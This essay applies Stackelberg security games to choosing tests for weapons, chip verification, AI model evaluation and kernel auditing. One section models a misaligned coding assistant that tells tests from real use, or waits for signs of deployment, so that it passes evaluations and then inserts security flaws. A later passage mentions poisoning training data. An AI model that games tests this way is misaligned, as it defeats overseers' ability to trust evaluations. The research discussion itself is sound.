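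The lottery designed for the enemy gives the swarm the most coverage of the five scenarios, while the one designed for tuning gives it the least, because heavy coverage would only tell the contractor where to tune. Each lottery does badly against the other threat. The one designed for the enemy exposes only 4.31 when the contractor tunes. The one designed for tuning lets the enemy cause a harm of 7.62 even if nobody has tuned the weapon, which is worse than the 6 from the best fixed pair. If the contractor has tuned for the swarm, a swarm test finds nothing to repair, so the enemy can cause the full harm of 10 however often the tester runs that test.

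The contractor's best plan is also to randomize, tuning for the swarm with probability 0.644, for the town with probability 0.554, and for the remaining scenarios with the probabilities in the third column. The contractor now has the tester's earlier role, guarding scenarios against an opponent who looks for unguarded ones.

Li and colleagues built *Catcher-Evader Games* around this symmetry. A catcher and one or more evaders place resources on sites. A player who puts an amount $x$ on a site where the other side puts $y$ receives

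$$(b + d\,y)\,x + a\,y.$$

Here $b$ is the basic value of being at the site, $d$ is the change when the other side is there too, and $a$ is the effect of the other side's presence alone. The value of $d$ is positive for the catcher and negative for each evader. For an attacker in a security game, $b$ is the gain from an unguarded target and $b+d$ is the gain from a guarded one. In a scored test the tester is the evader, so Li and colleagues count the questions the tester leaves out. This makes the tester a catcher who wants to leave out exactly what the test taker has memorized, and the same algorithm can solve both families of games.

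The framework also lets the two sides weigh questions differently, which makes commitment valuable again. Suppose the contractor loses one point for each failed scenario, whatever its harm. The tester can announce a coverage of 0.34 each for the unfamiliar drone and the clear day, and 0.33 each for the other four scenarios. The contractor then tunes for the two likeliest scenarios, which matter least, and the trial exposes a harm of 9.57. In a Nash equilibrium, where the contractor doesn't see the odds, the exposed harm is 7.13. But the announcement relies on a difference of 0.01 in coverage. A contractor who ignores that difference and tunes for the swarm and the town reduces the exposed harm to 5.67.

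Finding the best commitment is hard when there are several kinds of evader, or attacker types in a security game. Li and colleagues prove that it is strongly NP-hard even if each type can hit only one target. They prove this by turning satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values that meet a list of logical conditions, into a security game. Each variable becomes a pair of targets, the defender fully guards one of them, and the attacker types penalize any choice that breaks a condition.

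Nash equilibria look much easier to find, and they are interchangeable here too. The algorithm starts with no catcher resources and adds them gradually, rearranging the evaders with network-flow methods to keep the players in equilibrium. Li and colleagues ran it on random games with equal numbers of evaders and sites, using 20 games for each size. The number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the game's size, and the time per round grew roughly with its cube, so doubling the size should take about 16 times as long. They could prove only an exponential upper limit on the number of rounds, about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ for six evaders and six sites. A tester facing many possible contractors can therefore probably compute a Nash lottery, but may have to give up the extra benefit of steering them.

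### When preparation is what the tester wants

The tester should welcome a contractor's preparation for a swarm test if a weapon can pass only by being able to stop swarms. The same applies to every other scenario in the pool. The discussion above instead treats tuning as cheating.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates car safety, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Only about a tenth of vehicles earned a good rating at first. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), virtually all now do, and drivers of cars rated good are 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. Carmakers knew the test in advance, and preparing for it appears to have saved lives.

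However, carmakers prepared for exactly that test. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. In the worst, the structure intruded up to 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side. The institute later added a passenger-side test. If it had instead tossed a coin for the side once the design was final, it would have put similar pressure on carmakers with only one crash per model, but buyers would have learned about only one side of their car.

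Volkswagen's diesels had software that used speed, steering wheel position and air pressure to detect a laboratory test. It turned pollution controls on for the test and off again on the road, so the cars were no cleaner in normal driving. *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (Daly and Krisher, 2015) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tested the cars only on treadmill-like machines, and that university researchers exposed the scheme by testing on real roads. Choosing laboratory tests at random would not have exposed the cheating, because the software detected the laboratory itself. The EPA responded with a letter warning manufacturers to expect extra tests under any conditions that normal driving might involve, but the letter did not list those conditions (EPA, 2015).

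A weapons tester can therefore welcome preparation if the pool covers the conditions that matter and the weapon can't pass by recognising the test range. Training on the test is a familiar problem with AI models too. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examines the minimum number of a benchmark's datasets that a developer must include in training to rank a chosen model first. Finding that minimum is computationally hard in the worst case, but the paper computes it exactly for specific benchmarks, so the hardness offers little protection in practice.

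### When the system under test is the player

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule for recognising a test. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) consider AI systems that could work out such a rule themselves. They argue that test results will stop being informative about such systems unless testers plan for this ability, and that game theory can expose weak assumptions in the case for a system's safety.

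In one example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it never misbehaves, uses it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it prefers to insert security flaws. If a misaligned assistant misbehaved a fixed 1% of the time, a clean record would cut the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can always tell a test from real use, it behaves well in every test, and the probability stays at 50% after a clean record.

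The interesting case lies between these two. Suppose the assistant can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tasks, which game theorists call imperfect recall. It has to choose one probability of misbehaving, $p$, for tests and real use alike. If it gains 1 from each misuse and nothing from good behaviour, it maximises

$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p.$$

The best choice is $p = 1/1001$. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it misbehaves about 10 times in 10,000 uses. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to 27%. Doubling the number of tests barely changes the assistant's chance of passing but halves how often it misbehaves in use.

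The 37% figure assumes that the assistant places no value on well-behaved use. By the same formula, if it values such use a thousandth as much as misuse, it never misbehaves. If it instead dislikes such use a hundredth as much as it values misuse, it would rather not be used at all than behave well, and it misbehaves about 1% of the time and has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of passing. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these effects disciplining and screening, and show that with enough tests the tester can make either as strong as it likes.

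Even a rare clue can make tests ineffective. Suppose nothing reveals that a test is a test, but some real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real. In the coding example, if the sign appears in more than about 1 in 1,000 real tasks, the assistant does best to behave well until it sees one, so it passes every test. If the sign appears in 1% of real tasks, the assistant misbehaves about 100 times. Adding tests doesn't help, because it only gives the assistant more reason to wait for the sign. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that the value of extra tests depends on what the system can observe.

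A weapon may have plenty of clues that it is being tested. Its coordinates alone would show whether it is on a test range, and choosing scenarios at random can't hide them. One alternative is to rely less on detection. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies how to limit the information and discretion given to an AI whose alignment is unknown, which for a weapon could mean restricting the area or the types of target it may engage.

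Little of this applies to the software in most armed drones today. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the autonomy reportedly guiding drones in Ukraine as basic, and a program that only recognises tanks does not adjust its behaviour to pass a trial. The Stackelberg model fits better where a military uses a language model to choose targets or allocate forces, because language models were already recognising some safety tests as tests in early 2025.

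Simple software can still behave as if it were strategic, because repeated testing selects for whatever passes. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to eliminate fast-replicating digital organisms by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else. A contractor who keeps retraining a target recogniser until it passes at one desert range could get a similar result without intending it. The tester could check for this by replaying recorded engagements with the coordinates, date or background changed and seeing whether the weapon's decisions change.

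## Hardware verification with failure as the opponent

In chip design, verification means checking that a circuit does what its specification requires. A complete check covers every state the circuit can reach, which is often impossible, and verification can take up to 80% of the design process. Engineers therefore have to decide where to look for flaws, even when the flaws are accidental and don't respond to the test plan. Smith, Mayo and colleagues (2017), from Sandia National Laboratories and Vanderbilt University, treat this choice as a Stackelberg game in *Using computational game theory to guide verification and security in hardware designs*. The engineer leads by setting a level of effort for each part of the circuit, and an attacker who can run the same analysis tools then corrupts one part. They note that the attacker could also stand for random failure, but the one they model always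 does as much damage as possible.

### How far a fault spreads

The method first represents the circuit as a network. Each node is a one-bit memory cell together with the logic that sets its next value, and a link runs from one node to another if the first is an input to the second. Nodes correspond to scenarios in the testing game.

Each link needs a probability that a fault will cross it. The study uses influence, which is the chance that flipping one input changes the output:

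$$\text{Inf}_i(f) = \Pr[f(y) \neq f(y^{(i)})],$$

where $y^{(i)}$ is the input $y$ with bit $i$ flipped and every input is equally likely. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so flipping either input always changes the output and the influence is 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Flipping one of them matters only if the other is 1, so the influence is 0.5.

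A computer then starts a fault at one node, lets it cross each link with that link's probability, and repeats the simulation many times. This gives $\rho_{t'}(t)$, the chance that a fault at node $t$ reaches node $t'$. The approach comes from Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012), in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, who add the direct and indirect losses. If $v_t$ is the value of a node on its own, the total harm from an unverified fault there is

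$$h_t = v_t + \sum_{t' \neq t} \rho_{t'}(t)\, v_{t'}.$$

Suppose node A feeds node B through an XOR gate, B feeds node C through an AND gate, and each node is worth 1. A fault at A causes harm of 1 + 1 + 0.5, or 2.5. A fault at B causes harm of 1.5, and a fault at C causes harm of 1.

The calculation assumes that verifying a node does not stop faults from reaching it from other nodes. This is reasonable for logic gates, since a correct gate passes on the effects of a wrong input. The assumption also lets the engineer treat the nodes as separate targets once the simulation has set their values. Letchford and Vorobeychik applied the method to an internet map with 6,474 nodes, and the simulation and optimisation together took less than an hour.

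The formula printed in the hardware study multiplies the node's own value by the sum of the spreading losses instead of adding the two. Both are negative, so the product is positive. If every node is worth 1, only the sign is wrong. But if values differ, a node with no value of its own gets a total of zero, however much damage its faults cause downstream.

### Paying for effort instead of rationing it

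The airport and counter-drone games gave the leader a fixed number of resources. The hardware game has no such limit. Verifying node $t$ completely costs $c_t$, which is a base cost multiplied by the node's number of inputs, and the engineer chooses an effort $q_t$ between 0 and 1 for each node. The objective is to maximise

$$u - \sum_t c_t q_t,$$

where $u$ is the engineer's payoff from the attack. The rest of the mixed-integer program resembles ERASER, except that it marks every node that ties for the attacker's best choice instead of just one. The engineer's payoff is then the average over those nodes.

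The program as printed has a mistake. The utility definition multiplies the harm by $1-q_t$, the share of effort left undone, but the constraints multiply the attacker's payoff by $q_t$. Verifying a node then makes it more attractive to attack. If losses count as negative payoffs, the best plan is to verify nothing, which gives the attacker a payoff of zero at every node and uses no resources.

The error probably arose when the researchers simplified the earlier program in *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015). In that program, a defender chooses among several security settings for each target, with probabilities that add up to 1. If the settings are "verified" and "unverified", the second has probability $1-q_t$. The hardware version keeps only the "verified" setting and omits the $1-q_t$ term. The software behind the published results was presumably correct,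 because those results show plenty of verification at low prices.

With the term restored, the problem is simple enough to solve without the mixed-integer program. If $V$ is the most harm the attacker can expect, the engineer minimises

$$V + \sum_t c_t q_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad (1-q_t)h_t \le V \ \text{ for every node}.$$

As in the counter-drone trial, each node needs an effort of $1 - V/h_t$, or none if its harm is below $V$. Lowering $V$ by one unit costs $c_t/h_t$ for each node whose harm is above $V$. The engineer should therefore keep lowering $V$ until those ratios add up to more than 1.

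In the example, let A have four inputs and B and C two each:

| Cost per input | Effort on A | Effort on B | Effort on C | Harm from the best attack | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |

Smith and colleagues interpret high effort as a sign that a node is critical relative to its cost, but the corrected program doesn't support this. A node's cost helps determine where $V$ stops, but the order of the nodes depends only on harm. B has the most harm per unit of cost, yet A always gets at least as much effort as B.

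Letchford and Vorobeychik argue for prices on the grounds that a resource limit is often not a hard one and instead reflects the cost of getting more. That fairly describes engineers' time, and perhaps range days. But a price requires harm and effort to be in the same units, so a weapons tester would have to say how many range days it is worth spending to avoid a strike on civilians. A small change in the price can also change the plan a lot. In the example, raising the cost per input from 0.20 to 0.21 cuts the effort on C from 1 to 0, whereas a small change in a budget cap changes the plan only slightly. The hardware study tries a range of prices instead of choosing one, and a weapons tester should probably do the same.

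### Why an indifferent attacker chooses at random

The study replaces the usual tie-breaking rule with one in which an indifferent attacker picks at random among its best targets. Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford had proposed this rule in *Multi-Defender security games on networks* for games with several defenders, where the usual optimistic assumption that ties go in the defender's favour fails. Lou and colleagues give an example with two defenders, each protecting one target. If neither target is protected, the attacker is indifferent. Each defender then sees no reason to spend anything because it assumes the attacker will hit the other target, but one of them must be wrong.

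The hardware game has only one defender, and the attacker's gain is the engineer's loss, so, as in the counter-drone trial, it doesn't matter how the attacker breaks ties. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) uses the same property to show that its zero-sum game has a single value whichever best response the attacker picks. Verification costs don't change the result for the hardware game, since the engineer incurs them wherever the attack falls.

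Smith and colleagues kept the rule partly because they hoped to add more design teams later. Lou and colleagues found that separate defenders with independent targets tend to spend too much, because each wants to be slightly better protected than the others. Suppose ten contractors each build one part of a weapon, a successful attack on a part costs its contractor 5, and complete verification costs 1 per part. In equilibrium, all ten verify completely, spending a total of 10 to prevent a single loss of 5. A tester in charge of the whole weapon would avoid this competition.

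### One circuit and three altered copies

The researchers tried the method on a UART, a small circuit that sends and receives data one bit at a time. They used a clean reference version and three copies containing hardware Trojans, which are malicious design changes. They chose Trojans that could pass for honest design mistakes.

They then varied the base cost from 0.01 to 1 and counted a node as covered if it received any effort at all. Coverage was low at high prices and rose steeply once the base cost fell below about 0.1. For each altered copy they also marked a node affected by the flaw and noted its place in the list of efforts:

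| Copy | What the flaw does | Marked node | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| T400 | corrupts received data after a certain input | a register for received data | ahead of the node marked in T800 |
| T800 | wrongly signals that the receiver is ready | lowest bit of the receiver's state | top 12%; covered at a base cost of 0.15 or less |
| T900 | blocks transmission in rare states | the signal that enables sending | top 20% |

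An engineer working down the list would reach all three fairly early, but in a circuit with roughly 80 nodes, the top 20% is about 16 nodes. The study only ranks the nodes, so it doesn't show that verifying the marked ones would have exposed the flaws. The priority patterns of the four versions also looked much alike. The T400 register, for instance, ranked similarly in the other versions, so its rank reflects the register's importance and doesn't indicate whether someone has tampered with it.

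There is also reason to expect the method to miss some Trojans. Smith and colleagues note that Trojan detectors look for inputs with low influence because ordinary tests tend to miss them. If all 19 bits of T800's trigger must match, each has an influence of 1 in 262,144, so a fault in one of them hardly spreads in the simulation. The marked node ranks high because of the damage it can pass on, but the trigger itself could easily rank near the bottom.

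The game should have been compared with a plain ranking by harm, which gives the same order in the corrected program. The game adds only the amount of effort and the point at which to stop. Sandia's later work suggests that the network was the more useful part. National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia's patent, *FPGA/ASIC framework and method for requirements-based trust assessment*, builds the same kind of network and ranks nodes by rules that combine influence with rarely used logic and gaps in earlier tests, so low-influence triggers have at least a chance of being noticed. The 201 references on the official record of a 2025 Sandia survey, *A Survey on the Design, Detection, and Prevention of Pre-Silicon Hardware Trojans*, don't include the game.

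### A priority list is not a lottery

After solving the game, Smith and colleagues sort the nodes by effort and use the ranking as an order of work. They say the exact numbers don't translate into particular verification tasks. This approach is practical, but it gives up the guarantee the game was meant to provide.

If verifying each input costs 0.25, a lottery that verifies A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.33 costs 0.77 on average and limits the expected harm to 1. An engineer who instead ranks A and B by the same numbers and starts at the top verifies A completely. This raises the cost to 1, and an attacker who knows the ranking targets B and causes a harm of 1.5.

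The guarantee can hold without a lottery if 60% of the effort on a node finds a fault there 60% of the time. That may be roughly true of simulations that sample a node's states, but it is much less plausible for a mathematical proof, which may establish very little until it is finished.

*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017) is closer to the airport model. The attacker inserts one type of Trojan, and the defender, who can test for only $K$ types at once, chooses a probability distribution over sets of $K$ types. The game keeps the airport model's hard cap and randomness but leaves out the circuit's structure.

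### What changes when failure is hostile

A priority list makes sense if faults are accidental, because they don't shift in response to the list. But the list should then be different. If a fault is equally likely at each node, testing should start with the node that has the most harm per unit of cost, which is B. The study computes efforts for an attacker but then uses them as if faults were accidental.

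According to *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009), a defender facing chance events should concentrate resources where they have the most effect, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

Treating failure as hostile ignores how likely each fault is. An attacker can pick a fault that would arise by accident once in a million designs, so the plan assigns effort to that fault as readily as to a common one. The benefit is that the limit $V$ holds wherever a single fault is. Statisticians accept a similar tradeoff in minimax experimental design, which prepares for the least favourable case. However, the limit covers only one fault at a time, and accidental flaws often occur in groups.

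An engineer doesn't have to choose between the two views. Letchford and Vorobeychik include both, with a probability $r$ that a failure is deliberate and a probability $g_t$ that an accidental one starts at node $t$. In the notation used here, the engineer minimises

$$rV + (1-r)\sum_t g_t(1-q_t)h_t + \sum_t c_t q_t.$$

With equally likely accidents and a cost of 0.25 per input, the best plan for the three nodes is the same for any $r$ above 0.2. If more than one failure in five is deliberate, the engineer can therefore plan as if all failures were. Other circuits would have other thresholds, but the calculation shows how precisely the engineer needs to estimate $r$.

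Letchford and Vorobeychik also measured the effect of planning for an attacker when failures are actually random. The mistake mattered most when the cost of protection was intermediate, because a defender using either model protects nearly everything when protection is cheap and very little when it is very expensive. Weapons tests probably fall in the middle, since a programme can afford some of them but nowhere near all.

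### Valuing weapon scenarios by where errors lead

The harm of each scenario was an input to the counter-drone trial. Tracing how faults spread is one way to estimate that harm for a weapon whose perception errors can reach its targeting decisions. A wrong label from a camera does damage only if it changes the weapon's identification of an object and that identification then changes the decision to fire.

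Here is an invented example, in which a second sensor often corrects the camera in clear weather but seldom in fog, and a swarm leaves the operator little time to intervene:

| Scenario | Chance that a camera error changes the identification | Chance that a wrong identification changes the decision | Harm of a wrong decision | Harm of the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog over a town | 0.8 | 0.5 | 25 | 10 |
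| Fog over open country | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Swarm on a clear day | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Single drone on a clear day | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |

The last column multiplies the other three. With one perfect test and certain repair, the tester following the zero-sum formula from the counter-drone trial tests the foggy town with probability 0.71 and foggy open country with probability 0.29. The expected harm is at most 2.86, compared with 4 if the tester always chooses the town. The printed formula from the hardware study would fail here because the camera has no value of its own, which would make the product zero in every scenario.

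Testers could estimate the two probabilities by replaying recorded or simulated engagements with the camera's label changed to a wrong one and counting how often the later steps change. The idea is the same as flipping one bit of a circuit's input, except that testers use realistic inputs from the recordings instead of treating all inputs as equally likely. The replays don't need a firing range, so testers can reserve live runs for the scenarios where errors affect the most later steps.

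The map of connections has to be accurate where faults spread easily. In Letchford and Vorobeychik's simulations, a 1% chance of error about each possible link left the defender much more vulnerable when faults crossed links half the time, but made little difference when they crossed a tenth of the time. A weapon also has checks that a logic gate lacks. If the developer improves the operator's display after one test, wrong identifications may lead to fewer wrong shots in every scenario, so the tester has to recalculate the harms.

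Perception errors are also less independent in the field than in the simulation. Suppose the camera mislabels an object in 10% of frames and the weapon fires only after three matching labels in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three frames are wrong is 1 in 1,000. If fog causes the errors and lasts through all three frames, the chance is close to 1 in 10. Replays should therefore insert errors that last as long as real ones do, or the tester will badly undervalue the foggy scenarios.

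## AI models and operating systems: test budgets as security games in 2026

A company that sells a general-purpose AI model has to check how it behaves in coding, medicine, law and many other fields, and never has enough reviewers. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose assigning reviewers with a security game. The targets are the fields of use, which correspond to scenarios. The resources are the reviewers, who can be human experts, weaker AI models or teams of AI agents. The evaluating organization is the leader and commits to a lottery over assignments. The game determines only which field each reviewer examines, and the reviewer then tries to make the model fail in that field.

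The follower in this proposal represents either an attacker who exploits lightly checked fields or uncertainty about where the failures are. The two need different payoffs. Suppose the model errs in 10% of coding tasks, with a harm of 1 per error, and in 1% of medical tasks, with a harm of 30 per error. In ordinary use, the expected harm per task is 0.1 for coding and 0.3 for medicine. With one perfect reviewer, the formula from the counter-drone trial gives medicine a coverage of 0.75. If an attacker can find a failing prompt, however rare, the harms become 1 and 30, and medicine's coverage rises to 0.97.

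Kim and colleagues report no experiment, but they set out a research programme and list problems it would have to solve. The hardest may be valuing rare, severe failures. If 1,000 medical tests find no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 tests would find none about 5% of the time. If one failure causes a harm of 1,000, the expected harm per medical task could be anything from 0 to 3. Depending on the true value within that range, the only reviewer in the example could be sent always to coding or almost always to medicine.

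Reviewers also differ in which failures they miss. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of failures catch 91% together if their misses are independent, but only 70% if they miss the same ones. Many tasks also combine fields, so a model that writes software to calculate drug doses could fail in a way that neither a coding reviewer nor a medical reviewer would notice.

The same paper suggests a game for auditing training data, where the order of moves fits the game model better because anyone who plants bad examples has to do so before the audit. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that about 250 poisoned examples can corrupt a model, however large the dataset. Auditors who check a random tenth of the data will almost certainly see some of the 250, but if they recognise a poisoned example only 1% of the time, they have a 22% chance of catching any. A military that buys training images for a target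 recogniser has the same problem.

### Estimating payoffs from data

An algorithm's strategy can only be as good as the game it receives, as Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, point out. The malware-scanning study by MacQueen and Wright shows how far data can help. The defender can run up to four of 86 scanning tools, and the attacker picks a known software vulnerability to exploit. If the defender runs the set of tools $s$ against an attack on vulnerability $v$, the payoffs are

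$$F(s,v) = (1-p_{sv})\,r_v - \gamma_F\, k_v, \qquad L(s,v) = -(1-p_{sv})\,r_v - \gamma_L\, a_s.$$

Here $p_{sv}$ is the detection probability, $r_v$ the damage, $k_v$ the difficulty of the attack and $a_s$ the rate of false alarms. The two weights $\gamma$ convert attack difficulty and false alarms into the same units as damage. The researchers could not estimate the weights from data, so they tried a range of values.

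To estimate each detection probability, they took the malicious files aimed at a vulnerability and counted how many the tools had flagged. They added two imaginary detections and two imaginary misses to avoid extreme estimates from small samples, so a tool that caught the only file of its kind gets 3/5 instead of 1. The same adjustment would be sensible for weapons testers with three or four runs per scenario. They also counted detections for whole sets of tools instead of multiplying the rates of single tools. Earlier research had found six tools that gave nearly identical labels to 98% of files, so running all six would add little. Counting by set is one way to handle reviewers whose errors overlap, but it took 3,515 labelled files.

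A perfect defence with no false alarms would score 0:

| Tools allowed at once | Best fixed set | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.528 | −2.341 |
| 2 | −2.601 | −2.270 |
| 3 | −2.599 | −2.269 |
| 4 | −2.591 | −2.269 |

A lottery that picks a single tool does better than the best fixed set of four tools. It also beat picking among all sets with equal odds, using the set with the best average detection rate, and using the set with the best expected payoff against past attacks.

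The lottery could not have done worse than a fixed set, however, because a fixed set is a lottery with one possible draw and the simulated attacker has exactly the payoffs that the solver assumed. Only the size of the gap is informative. It depends on the payoffs, and the part of them that reflects an attack's difficulty appears to be reversed. MacQueen and Wright treat a high exploitability score in the US National Vulnerability Database as a sign of a difficult attack, but a high score means an easy one, so the model reduces the attacker's payoff most for the easiest attacks.

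Weapons testers could similarly estimate detection probabilities from earlier trials in which they already knew about a flaw. To model the enemy's preferences, MacQueen and Wright suggest that a cautious defender assume the attacker gains as much as the defender loses, as in the counter-drone trial.

The study also treats each attack as a separate game, but an attacker who can resend the same file gets a new draw each time. If the lottery catches the file 80% of the time, five attempts have a 67% chance of getting it through at least once. A contractor who can resubmit an unrepaired weapon after a failed trial has the same advantage, unless a failure leads to closer inspection.

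### Searching an operating system in rounds

*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) applies a security game to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An AI model spends the test budget in rounds, dividing it among parts of the kernel and several tools. Some tools read the code without running it, while others, called fuzzers, feed it unusual inputs until something crashes. The attacker, who may be an advanced hacking group, an opportunist or an insider, each with a stated probability, chooses a path from an entry point, through the kernel's functions, to a goal such as full control of the machine. The solver is a version of DOBSS, the program that produced the Los Angeles airport schedules.

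Let $c_f$ be the share of effort on function $f$ and $\rho_f$ the detection probability there. An attacker of type $\theta$ who takes path $P$ receives

$$F^\theta(P) = \sum_{f \in P} \left[(1-c_f\rho_f)\,R_f^\theta - c_f\rho_f\, D_f^\theta\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward from an undetected flaw and $D$ the cost of being caught. The defender receives

$$L^\theta(P) = \sum_{f \in P} \left[c_f(v_f\rho_f\eta_f - \lambda a_f) - (1-c_f)\,I_f^\theta\right].$$

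The defender's gain is the value $v$ of a flaw times the chance of finding it times the confidence $\eta$ of a later check. The defender loses $\lambda a$ to false alarms and suffers damage $I$ where it has not looked.

The two formulas don't fit together. If a function gets full effort from a tool that finds only 10% of flaws, the attacker still collects 90% of the reward, but the defender's damage is zero. The last term should probably use $1-c_f\rho_f$. The formulas also give each extra hour of effort the same value, whereas Mishra's own model of fuzzing has diminishing returns. If one hour finds a flaw 10% of the time, ten hours find it 65% of the time and twenty hours 88%. Since $c_f$ is a share of effort, the main algorithm, much like the priority list in the hardware study, has no random draw to keep secret.

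After each round, the program updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For example, if a function has a 20% chance of containing a flaw and a tool raises an alert on 60% of flawed functions and 10% of sound ones, an alert raises that chance to 60% and a clean result lowers it to 10%. The program then solves the game again with the remaining budget. The beliefs help determine which attack paths the solver considers, through a score that combines belief, severity and ease of reach, but they don't appear in the payoff formulas. A confirmed flaw also starts a search for similar code elsewhere, and the program removes the attack routes that the defender has closed.

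### How much of the gain comes from the game

Mishra tested the system on 847 kernel flaws from 2019 to 2025 by running it on older versions that still contained them:

| Method | Hours to first confirmed flaw | Severity found per unit of budget | False-alarm rate at human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort everywhere | 14.2 | 0.31 | 42.7% |
| Most frequently changed code first | 11.8 | 0.39 | 38.2% |
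| Fuzzing only | 8.4 | 0.42 | 31.4% |
| Code analysis only | 9.7 | 0.59 | 47.3% |
| Several AI agents, no game | 5.1 | 0.81 | 24.6% |
| VCAO without the search for similar flaws | 3.8 | 1.02 | 15.3% |
| VCAO | 3.2 | 1.13 | 15.1% |

VCAO's headline result is 2.7 times as much severity per unit of budget as fuzzing alone. Compared with AI agents that don't use the game, the ratio is 1.4, and it falls to 1.26 without the search for similar flaws, which needs no game theory. The advertised 68% cut in false alarms is relative to the worst method in the table, and the cut relative to the other AI agents is 39%.

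A second experiment removed one part of VCAO at a time. Replacing the game with a bandit rule, which favours options that have done well or have had few tries, lowered the score from 1.13 to 0.89, a loss of about a third of the improvement over fuzzing. Freezing the beliefs instead lowered the score to 0.78. The losses from removing each of the six parts add up to 109%, so they overlap and don't measure separate contributions.

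Even that third may have little to do with anticipating an attacker, because old flaws don't move in response to the search. On this measure, a program that maximised the expected severity found should do at least as well as one that guards against a strategic opponent. None of the baselines is described as doing that with VCAO's information, so the game may have outperformed them because its payoffs included severity and attack paths. All 847 flaws were public, and the AI model's training data may have described some of them. That would have helped VCAO against fuzzing, though not necessarily against the other AI agents.

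Mishra also gives a guarantee on regret, the total shortfall compared with the best fixed allocation in hindsight. It adapts a result from Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*. For $T$ rounds, $n$ functions and $K$ kinds of flaw, regret grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{T\,n^2 K \log(nK)}.$$

With 500 functions, ten kinds of flaw and a hidden constant of 1, the bound on the average shortfall drops below 1 only after about 21 million rounds, or 400 years at one round every ten minutes. If payoffs are also around 1, the guarantee is useless in practice, although the system may learn much faster than the bound implies.

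### When repeated testing repairs everything

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when a defender who keeps finding and repairing flaws eventually finishes. Their answer for a finite list of attacks has three conditions. Every unrepaired flaw must have at least some fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of discovery in each round, every repair must work, and later updates must not undo it. The chance that any of $N$ flaws remains after $t$ rounds is then at most

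$$N(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

The best lottery in the counter-drone trial fails the first condition because it never tests the clear day. With equal odds for the six scenarios and two perfect tests per round, $\varepsilon = 1/3$ and the bound falls below 5% after 12 rounds. A tester who works through the list two at a time finishes in three rounds. With 13,824 scenarios and forty runs per round, testing the list in order takes 346 rounds, while the bound for fresh random draws takes about 4,300 rounds to fall below 5%. Random draws waste many runs on scenarios that have already passed, so the lottery's odds should depend on earlier rounds.

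Repairs that fix whole families of flaws save far more test runs. Suppose the 13,824 scenarios fall into 96 families of 144 and the tester picks one scenario at random for each run. If a repair fixes only the scenario tested, the tester needs about 140,000 runs on average to clear the list. If it fixes the whole family, the average falls to about 494. This calculation applies the earlier grouping assumption to repairs.

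The condition on later updates is hard to meet for learned software. If each open flaw has a one-third chance of repair per round and each repaired flaw has a 10% chance of returning, about 23% of the flaws will be open at any time, however long testing continues. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that every update should pass all earlier attack cases, along with harmless cases that the system must not block. For a weapon, the harmless cases would correspond to real targets it must still engage, so a weapon that never fires can't pass. Rerunning old cases uses part of the budget.

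If the list of scenarios keeps growing, for instance because enemies develop new drones, the tester may eventually deal with each scenario but never finish the list.

### When testing deters an attacker

The second half of the paper asks how much to spend on testing, with no choice among targets. The defender finds flaws at rate $m$ and repairs exploited ones at rate $\mu$. The attacker sees both rates and chooses an effort $a$, which finds flaws at rate $ra$ and costs $k$ per unit. If using a flaw is worth $v$ per unit of time, the attacker expects

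$$\frac{v}{\mu}\cdot\frac{ra}{ra+m} - ka.$$

The fraction with $ra$ is the chance of finding the flaw before the defender does, and $1/\mu$ is the average time until repair. The first unit of effort is worth about $vr/(m\mu)$, so the attacker gives up once

$$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{k}.$$

Doubling the repair rate therefore brings deterrence closer by as much as doubling the discovery rate does. For a weapon, this means how quickly updates reach units in the field matters as much as testing.

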